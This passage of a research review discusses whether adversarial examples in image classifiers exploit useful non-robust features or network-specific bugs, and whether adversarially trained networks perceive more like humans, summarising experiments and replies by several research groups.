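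Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features contribute. Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be certified with simple algebra, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. After training on $D_{rand}$, it scored 23.5% on the true CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features do leak into that dataset. A full network reached 63.3%, though Goh gives this figure as 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The ten features therefore recover about a quarter of the full network's above-chance accuracy, and more complex robust features might recover more. After training on $D_{det}$, the linear classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected from the ear-shape example.

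Goh (2019) raised a further objection, about the definition of a non-robust feature, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Goh looked for useful, non-robust features among simple linear patterns that separate trucks from frogs, but the less robust patterns were also less useful. Goh found such features only by combining patterns.

One way to get a useful, non-robust feature is to add up many weak, fragile patterns, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. The other is to mix a useful, robust feature with a useless one that an attacker can change. Suppose the robust feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and an unrelated feature has a correlation of 0 but can be moved by 2. An equal mixture of the two, rescaled to variance 1, has a correlation of about 0.42, and the attacker can move it by more than 1. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful,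 non-robust feature, even though its correlation with the label comes entirely from the robust feature.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that $D_{det}$ rules it out as an explanation of their results. An attack on a contaminated feature would change only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a new network would learn to associate it with the wrong label, and accuracy on the true labels would collapse.

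Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of a useful, non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, another function agrees with it on all real pictures but changes wildly between them, and this function meets the definition. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features unless the definition restricts which functions count. The experiments avoid this problem because they concern functions that networks actually learn.

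### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran also built adversarial examples that contain no useful features, by searching for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still give the right answer. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples transferred 52.1% of the time.

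Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table gives each new network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, measured first against the true labels and then with every label shifted to the next class. The first two rows are from Ilyas and colleagues, and the rest are from Nakkiran.

| Perturbations in the training set | True labels | Shifted labels |
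|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| PGD against a robust network, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Non-transferring, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing about the true labels from the non-transferring perturbations. It learned to classify dogs as "frog", as a person would from the same pictures. Engstrom and colleagues took this as further support for their account of transfer, because perturbations that fool only one network contained no features that another could learn.

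The PGD rows agree less well. Engstrom and colleagues cite the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that networks learned the non-robust features in preference to the robust ones, but in Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ replication the preference is reversed. Nakkiran used a smaller network, ten PGD steps instead of 100, and different budgets, so the preference evidently depends on the set-up. Both experiments still support the more modest claim that the networks did not rely only on visible content. A network that did would score close to zero on the true labels, and 23.7% is far above that.

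Nakkiran's other example has no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white even under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But after a network was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fit 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to classify nearly identical pictures differently. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

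Engstrom and colleagues replied that repairing bugs will not remove the vulnerability as long as useful, non-robust features remain. They did not mean that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. A network might, for instance, need a particular design to learn a given non-robust feature. Their thesis is weaker than the paper's title, and Nakkiran's examples do not contradict it.

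### Learning from another network's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are not perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label all 50,000 training pictures. A new network trained only on the 18,768 pictures that the first had mislabelled, with those wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the correctly labelled test set.

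Another version used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and on this view training on $D_{det}$ is also distillation.

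Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had proposed this kind of distillation. The first network can pass on only the features it uses, and the second will do well on new pictures only if those features are useful. If the first network labels a horse on grass as a "frog", it passes on the link between green backgrounds and frogs, a link that often holds. They also pointed to Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, where the attacked network agrees with the labels too. If distillation alone were enough, a new network trained on those examples would learn the true classes, but it does not.

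Wallace's result does show that success with wrong labels doesn't prove a network used invisible patterns. In Wallace's data, the mistakes may follow visible similarities such as the green background. That explanation doesn't apply to $D_{det}$, because its labels follow a fixed order unrelated to how the pictures look.

### Other kinds of learning

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help when training does not use labels. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures to match the features of either a robust or a standard network, then trained networks on them in four ways: ordinary training with labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. For each method, they fitted a simple classifier to what the network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after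 the same training on the original pictures.

The worst of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well only in training with labels. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

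This finding narrows the 2019 account without refuting it. Non-robust features can be useful for predicting labels even if they don't help a network fill in hidden patches. But the finding weakens the idea that any model will learn these features from the data, and transfer seems to require similar training as well as similar images.

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test models trained on the rebuilt robust pictures. Standard training with labels gave a robust accuracy of about 19% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and about 12% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The $\ell_2$ result was close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported, but it was only 8.24% without the usual random flips and crops during training.

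### Sorting features from bugs

To estimate how many adversarial examples exploit features and how many are bugs, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used four extra copies of the attacked network, each trained from a different random start. They measured how much a perturbation changes the copies' average output, and divided by the typical difference in output between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies also predict a different class, so the perturbation changed features that they share. A score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a bug specific to the attacked network.

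For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful PGD examples that scored below 0.10 fell steeply as the $\ell_\infty$ budget grew:

| Budget | Share scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Bugs are therefore common among the smallest perturbations, even without a deliberate search like Nakkiran's. At the usual budget of 8/255, almost all the examples exploit something that the copies share. After small flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while Nakkiran's kind returned to the original label 85.7% of the time.

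Crawford and colleagues replicated the relabelling experiments, with accuracies of 62.0% for $D_{rand}$ and 33.4% for $D_{det}$. A network trained on the rebuilt robust pictures had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so bugs were not the main reason for the low robust accuracy. When the group used this network as the filter for another round of rebuilding, the resulting pictures looked like their random starting points, as they do when the filter is a standard network.

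The network had apparently gone back to using non-robust features, so the rebuilt pictures must still have contained some. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are themselves partly made of non-robust ones, which would make it impossible to separate the two completely. The first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues still shows that changing the data can change robustness, and $D_{det}$ does not depend on separating the two kinds of feature.

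The scores have a weakness too. All the copies have the same design and the same training, so a fault that such networks share would count as a feature of the data.

### Superposition

An account from research on the inner workings of networks proposes a fault of just this shared kind. In that field, a "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its internal activity, whether or not it predicts a label. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has neurons. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

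$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

This sum, called interference, stays small for an ordinary picture because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, raising each one's activation by 0.1 adds 1 to the reading of $j$. The perturbation would look like noise because most of these features have nothing to do with the target.

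Elhage and colleagues found in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small artificial networks become more vulnerable as they store more features per dimension, but they hesitated to say how far this explains real adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduces superposition in networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons. In real image classifiers, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second network can reconstruct the classifier's activity from a few directions at a time. Reconstruction was better for more robust classifiers, as they had predicted. They could not change superposition in a real network to test whether robustness changes as a result.

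Gorton and Lewis explain the $D_{det}$ result by supposing that perturbations contain mixtures of useful internal features, from which a new network can learn. They did not test this, but there is better evidence on transfer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used artificial networks simple enough that they could calculate the best attack from the feature directions, and PGD found nearly the same attack. As the feature arrangements in separate networks became more similar, transfer rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the training data shape these arrangements, so data still matter on this account. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as a complement to the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

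The link between superposition and vulnerability could also arise because a network that stores more features gives an attacker more features to manipulate, an explanation that favours the 2019 account. If narrow layers force more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be more vulnerable than shallow and wide ones, yet Huang and colleagues reported the opposite in 2022. In an online discussion, Xander Davies objected that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. The reply was that a thin layer still has to hold more information per neuron. Neither side had measured superposition in these networks.

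Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts. The experiment used artificial data with 30 strong inputs to represent robust features and 70 weak inputs to represent non-robust ones. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak inputs at all four settings tested. With standard training, it kept all 100 inputs at two of those settings. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer features to store.

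The test was easy, however, because the attacker's budget was roughly 1 and no weak input exceeded 0.2, so the attacker could completely overwrite any of them. The network's task was also to reproduce its input rather than predict labels, so "non-robust" here meant only that an input was weak.

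## Do adversarially trained networks see more as people do?

If adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns that people do not notice, the network should respond more to what people do notice. Tsipras and colleagues supported this idea with example images of the loss gradient, in which the strongest pixels are those that most affect the loss. The images looked like noise for standard networks but traced the edges of the object for adversarially trained ones. The group only clipped and rescaled the gradient values, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get anything recognisable from a standard network's gradients.

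The group also ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training. When the attack targeted an adversarially trained network, the altered picture often looked like a real example of another class. With a standard network, it looked like the original with noise added. For the adversarially trained network, blending from the original to the altered picture gave a smooth change from one class to the other, with plausible pictures in between. Until then, such blends had mostly required generative models, which are trained to produce images.

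This was visual inspection. The group did not measure agreement with human observers, and called its gradient experiments "only exploratory".

A standard network's noisy gradient may accurately show which features the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that methods that clean up a standard network's explanations to make them readable hide predictive features the network relies on. In their view, an explanation can be both readable and faithful only if training has discouraged the network from using non-robust features.

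### Why gradients might become recognisable

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a reason for the edge-like gradients, using a task with two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class:

$$y \in \{-1,+1\}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*, \Sigma_*)$$

The class centres lie at $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how far the points spread in each direction. Training produces estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ of these parameters, and the classifier outputs the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The gradient of this score with respect to $x$ points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which can be far from the direction of the line between the centres.

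Suppose each example consists of two numbers, and the two classes have centres at $(1, 0.2)$ and $(-1, -0.2)$, with standard deviations of 1 in the first number and 0.1 in the second. The second number predicts the class better, because its centres are two standard deviations from zero and the first number's are only one. But an attacker can move the second number from one class centre to the other with a change of 0.4, while the first number needs a change of 2. Standard training gives the two numbers weights of 1 and 20, so the gradient points almost entirely along the second number, 76 degrees away from the line between the centres.

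Theorem 2 of the paper states that adversarial training with a small enough $\ell_2$ budget learns the same centres but a different spread:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma_* + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_* + \tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which describes equal spread in every direction. $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows, and for tiny budgets it is so large that the formula gives $\Sigma_*$. With $\lambda = 10$, the learned variance of the first number rises only from 1 to 1.19, but the second's rises from 0.01 to 0.137. The weights become 0.84 and 1.46, and the angle shrinks to 49 degrees.

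Adversarial training has thus blended two measures of distance. In the data's own measure, a step of 0.1 in the second number is as large as a step of 1 in the first, whereas the attacker's norm gives steps of the same size in either number equal weight. Theorem 3 also shows that, for the worst placement of the class centres, the gradient lies closer to the line between them after adversarial training. If something similar happens with photographs, following the gradient would move a picture towards the typical appearance of another class.

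The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for every placement of the centres, and it covers a linear classifier on two clouds, which is much simpler than a deep network. It also uses no facts about human vision. Ilyas and colleagues describe the attacker's norm as a prior, an assumption that training imposes on the features regardless of the data. This prior treats changes within the budget as unimportant, and the resulting network can be only as human-like as that assumption.

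### Where the budget fits people poorly

People also ignore many changes far outside the usual perturbation budgets, such as fog. One comment in the Distill discussion reported that adversarial training cut accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. The training made networks more resistant to fine-grained disturbances but less resistant to ones that vary slowly across the picture. The commenters concluded that these networks favour different superficial patterns rather than fewer.

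Engstrom and colleagues agreed that changes bounded by an $\ell_p$ norm are a very small part of what a network should withstand, and did not dispute the fog result. They added that more examples of useful patterns that people cannot interpret would strengthen their thesis. In one example the commenters had mentioned, networks reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet from pictures filtered so heavily that they look plain grey.

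The fog result does not hold for every disturbance. On most of the medical image sets that Mouton and colleagues used, adversarial training helped against a mixture of blur, noise and contrast changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test with pictures partly covered by geometric masks. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. An adversarially fine-tuned network also held up well, while the other networks often lost much of their accuracy even at the easy level.

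The budget can also allow changes that people notice. Bartoldson and colleagues found pictures altered in this way in CIFAR-10, and *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes others from CIFAR-100 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Both the network and people overwhelmingly took one altered picture of a house for a road, and people consistently saw an altered sea as a mountain. Adversarial training keeps the original label, such as "house", and so trains the network to give a different answer from the one people give.

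### Style transfer and the robustness of layers

Style transfer repaints one picture in the style of another. A program adjusts the pixels until the activity in a network's layers matches the content of the first picture and the style of the second. It works well with VGG, an older network design, and poorly with a standard ResNet. Another Distill commenter replaced the ResNet's weights with adversarially trained ones, changed nothing else in the code, and got far better pictures. These pictures were slightly noisier than VGG's, and the commenter had picked the best output for each network by eye.

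This was puzzling because VGG's predictions are not especially robust, so Engstrom and colleagues measured the robustness of single layers. They calculated how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, and divided that by the typical distance between the outputs for two different pictures. VGG's first few layers, which style transfer uses, were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. When they used one layer at a time for style transfer, VGG's early layers worked and its late ones failed, while even the last layer of the adversarially trained ResNet gave some result.

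The early layers of a standard network can therefore respond to visible patterns even when the network's predictions are fragile. But the repainted pictures were again judged by eye to "work".

### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the large perturbations of Tsipras and colleagues on people. They recruited 119 participants online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations came from a standard ResNet-50 or from versions adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

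At a perturbation size of 30, attacks on the network trained with a budget of 3 changed people's answers on about 90% of trials. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people, and blending in part of a real picture of the target class within the same size limit had almost none either. The method also worked on arbitrary photographs from the internet, with a success rate of 55%.

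These perturbations had a size of 30, ten times the training budget. Spread evenly, a perturbation of this size would change each of the picture's 150,528 values by about 20 steps out of 255. That is still small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, about 130, and random noise of size 30 doesn't affect what people recognise.

The match with people was incomplete. People needed perturbations about twice as large as a second, separately trained robust network did to make the same share of errors. Perturbations made with the network trained with a budget of 10 changed people's answers less efficiently than those made with the network trained with a budget of 3, so more robustness did not always help. Gaziv and colleagues tested only one network design, and participants had to pick one of nine answers even if a picture looked like none of them.

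### Pictures that a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples rely on small changes that alter a network's output but make little difference to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied the opposite case, in which images look different to people but not to the network. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural picture. The network responds to the resulting image, called a model metamer, in almost the same way as to the natural picture from that layer onwards. If the network is insensitive only to differences that people also disregard, a metamer of a dog picture should look like a dog.

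Adversarial training does not guarantee that a network sees more as people do. A program that answers "dog" to every input never changes its answer under attack, but it also labels television static "dog".

The 12 image experiments used 400 photographs in 16 categories and included 270 participants. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose a category. For standard networks, their recognition of metamers fell towards chance in the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Last-layer metamers were no easier to recognise when the networks had been trained without labels, or on pictures altered to discourage reliance on texture.

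In two of the experiments, with 20 participants each, adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people for every network tested, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But late-layer metamers never became as recognisable as natural pictures, and participants had only 16 answers to choose from, which made recognition look better than it was.

Feather and colleagues tested whether more robust networks had more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks the correlation was 0.73, mainly because of the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two other networks resisted attacks about equally well through changes to their design, yet one had much more recognisable metamers than the other. Something about adversarial training evidently makes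 metamers more recognisable, but a robustness score does not measure how human-like a network is.

Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks better than those of standard ones. Each standard network seems to ignore some differences between images that other networks respond to, and adversarial training removes some of these idiosyncrasies. This explains why adversarial training makes a network's responses more human-like even though it uses no data on human vision.

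### Other comparisons

The metamer test uses synthetic images, but researchers can also compare the mistakes that networks and people make. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that robust networks still make different mistakes from people. The paper also cites evidence that training networks to match activity in the visual cortex of monkeys made them more robust and made them agree better with people.

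*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural pictures with those among the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. The overlap was at chance for standard networks and only slightly above it for the most robust ones. The study had no human participants, and natural pictures are an indirect stand-in for human perception. But the result fits the metamer experiments, since even robust networks confidently classify many inputs that look nothing like photographs.

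### Can people see non-robust features?

The account of Ilyas and colleagues assumes that people don't use the patterns in ordinary adversarial examples. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often guess which labels a machine gave to images designed to fool it, including images that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied widely from person to person and from image to image. Participants seemed to guess from superficial clues such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

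Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used a design that makes this kind of guessing harder. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of altered copies of the same picture. For example, one copy of an omelette picture might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With no time limit, participants chose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck. Someone who always chose the cleaner copy, or always the more distorted one, could not answer both questions correctly.

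When the perturbation changed pixel values by at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy it favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose that copy on 85.3% of trials. The human effect was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 participants, also found it. People are therefore slightly sensitive to these patterns, although they rarely misclassified the pictures when asked directly what they showed.

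A further experiment with 396 people compared perturbations made with two network designs of nearly equal accuracy. Participants preferred those from a self-attention network, which combines information from across the whole image, to those from a convolutional network, which builds up information from small neighbourhoods. The preferred perturbations contained more edges. So a network's design can also affect how well its responses match people's.

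*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests why people might be slightly sensitive to non-robust features. Some of these may respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Because an attacker can alter that texture alone while a person sees the whole dog, the features would be fragile and hard to recognise in isolation, but still related to what people see.

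To test this, they trained networks on relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, as in the random-label and shifted-label datasets. They then tested them on pictures rebuilt from the features of another network, adversarially trained with various $\ell_2$ budgets. These pictures were supposed to contain only robust features. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, a network that had learned only non-robust ones should score 10%, the chance level.

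| Training pictures | Original test set | Rebuilt, ε = 0 | Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | Rebuilt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Random-label | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Shifted-label | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

In the top row, an ordinary network recognises pictures rebuilt from a slightly robust network much better than those rebuilt from a standard one. Slightly robust networks apparently rely more on features that other networks share. Targeted adversarial examples made with slightly robust networks also transferred far better.

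Robust features that leaked into the training set could explain the scores above 10% in the random-label row. They can't explain the scores in the shifted-label row, but there the scores on pictures rebuilt from robust networks are only one to four points above chance.

If the rebuilt pictures still contain some non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues concluded, a network could get even this small excess over chance by using those features directly. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, which is close to what Springer and colleagues propose. If that is right, no rebuilding method of this kind can produce a test set free of non-robust features, which the experiment needs.
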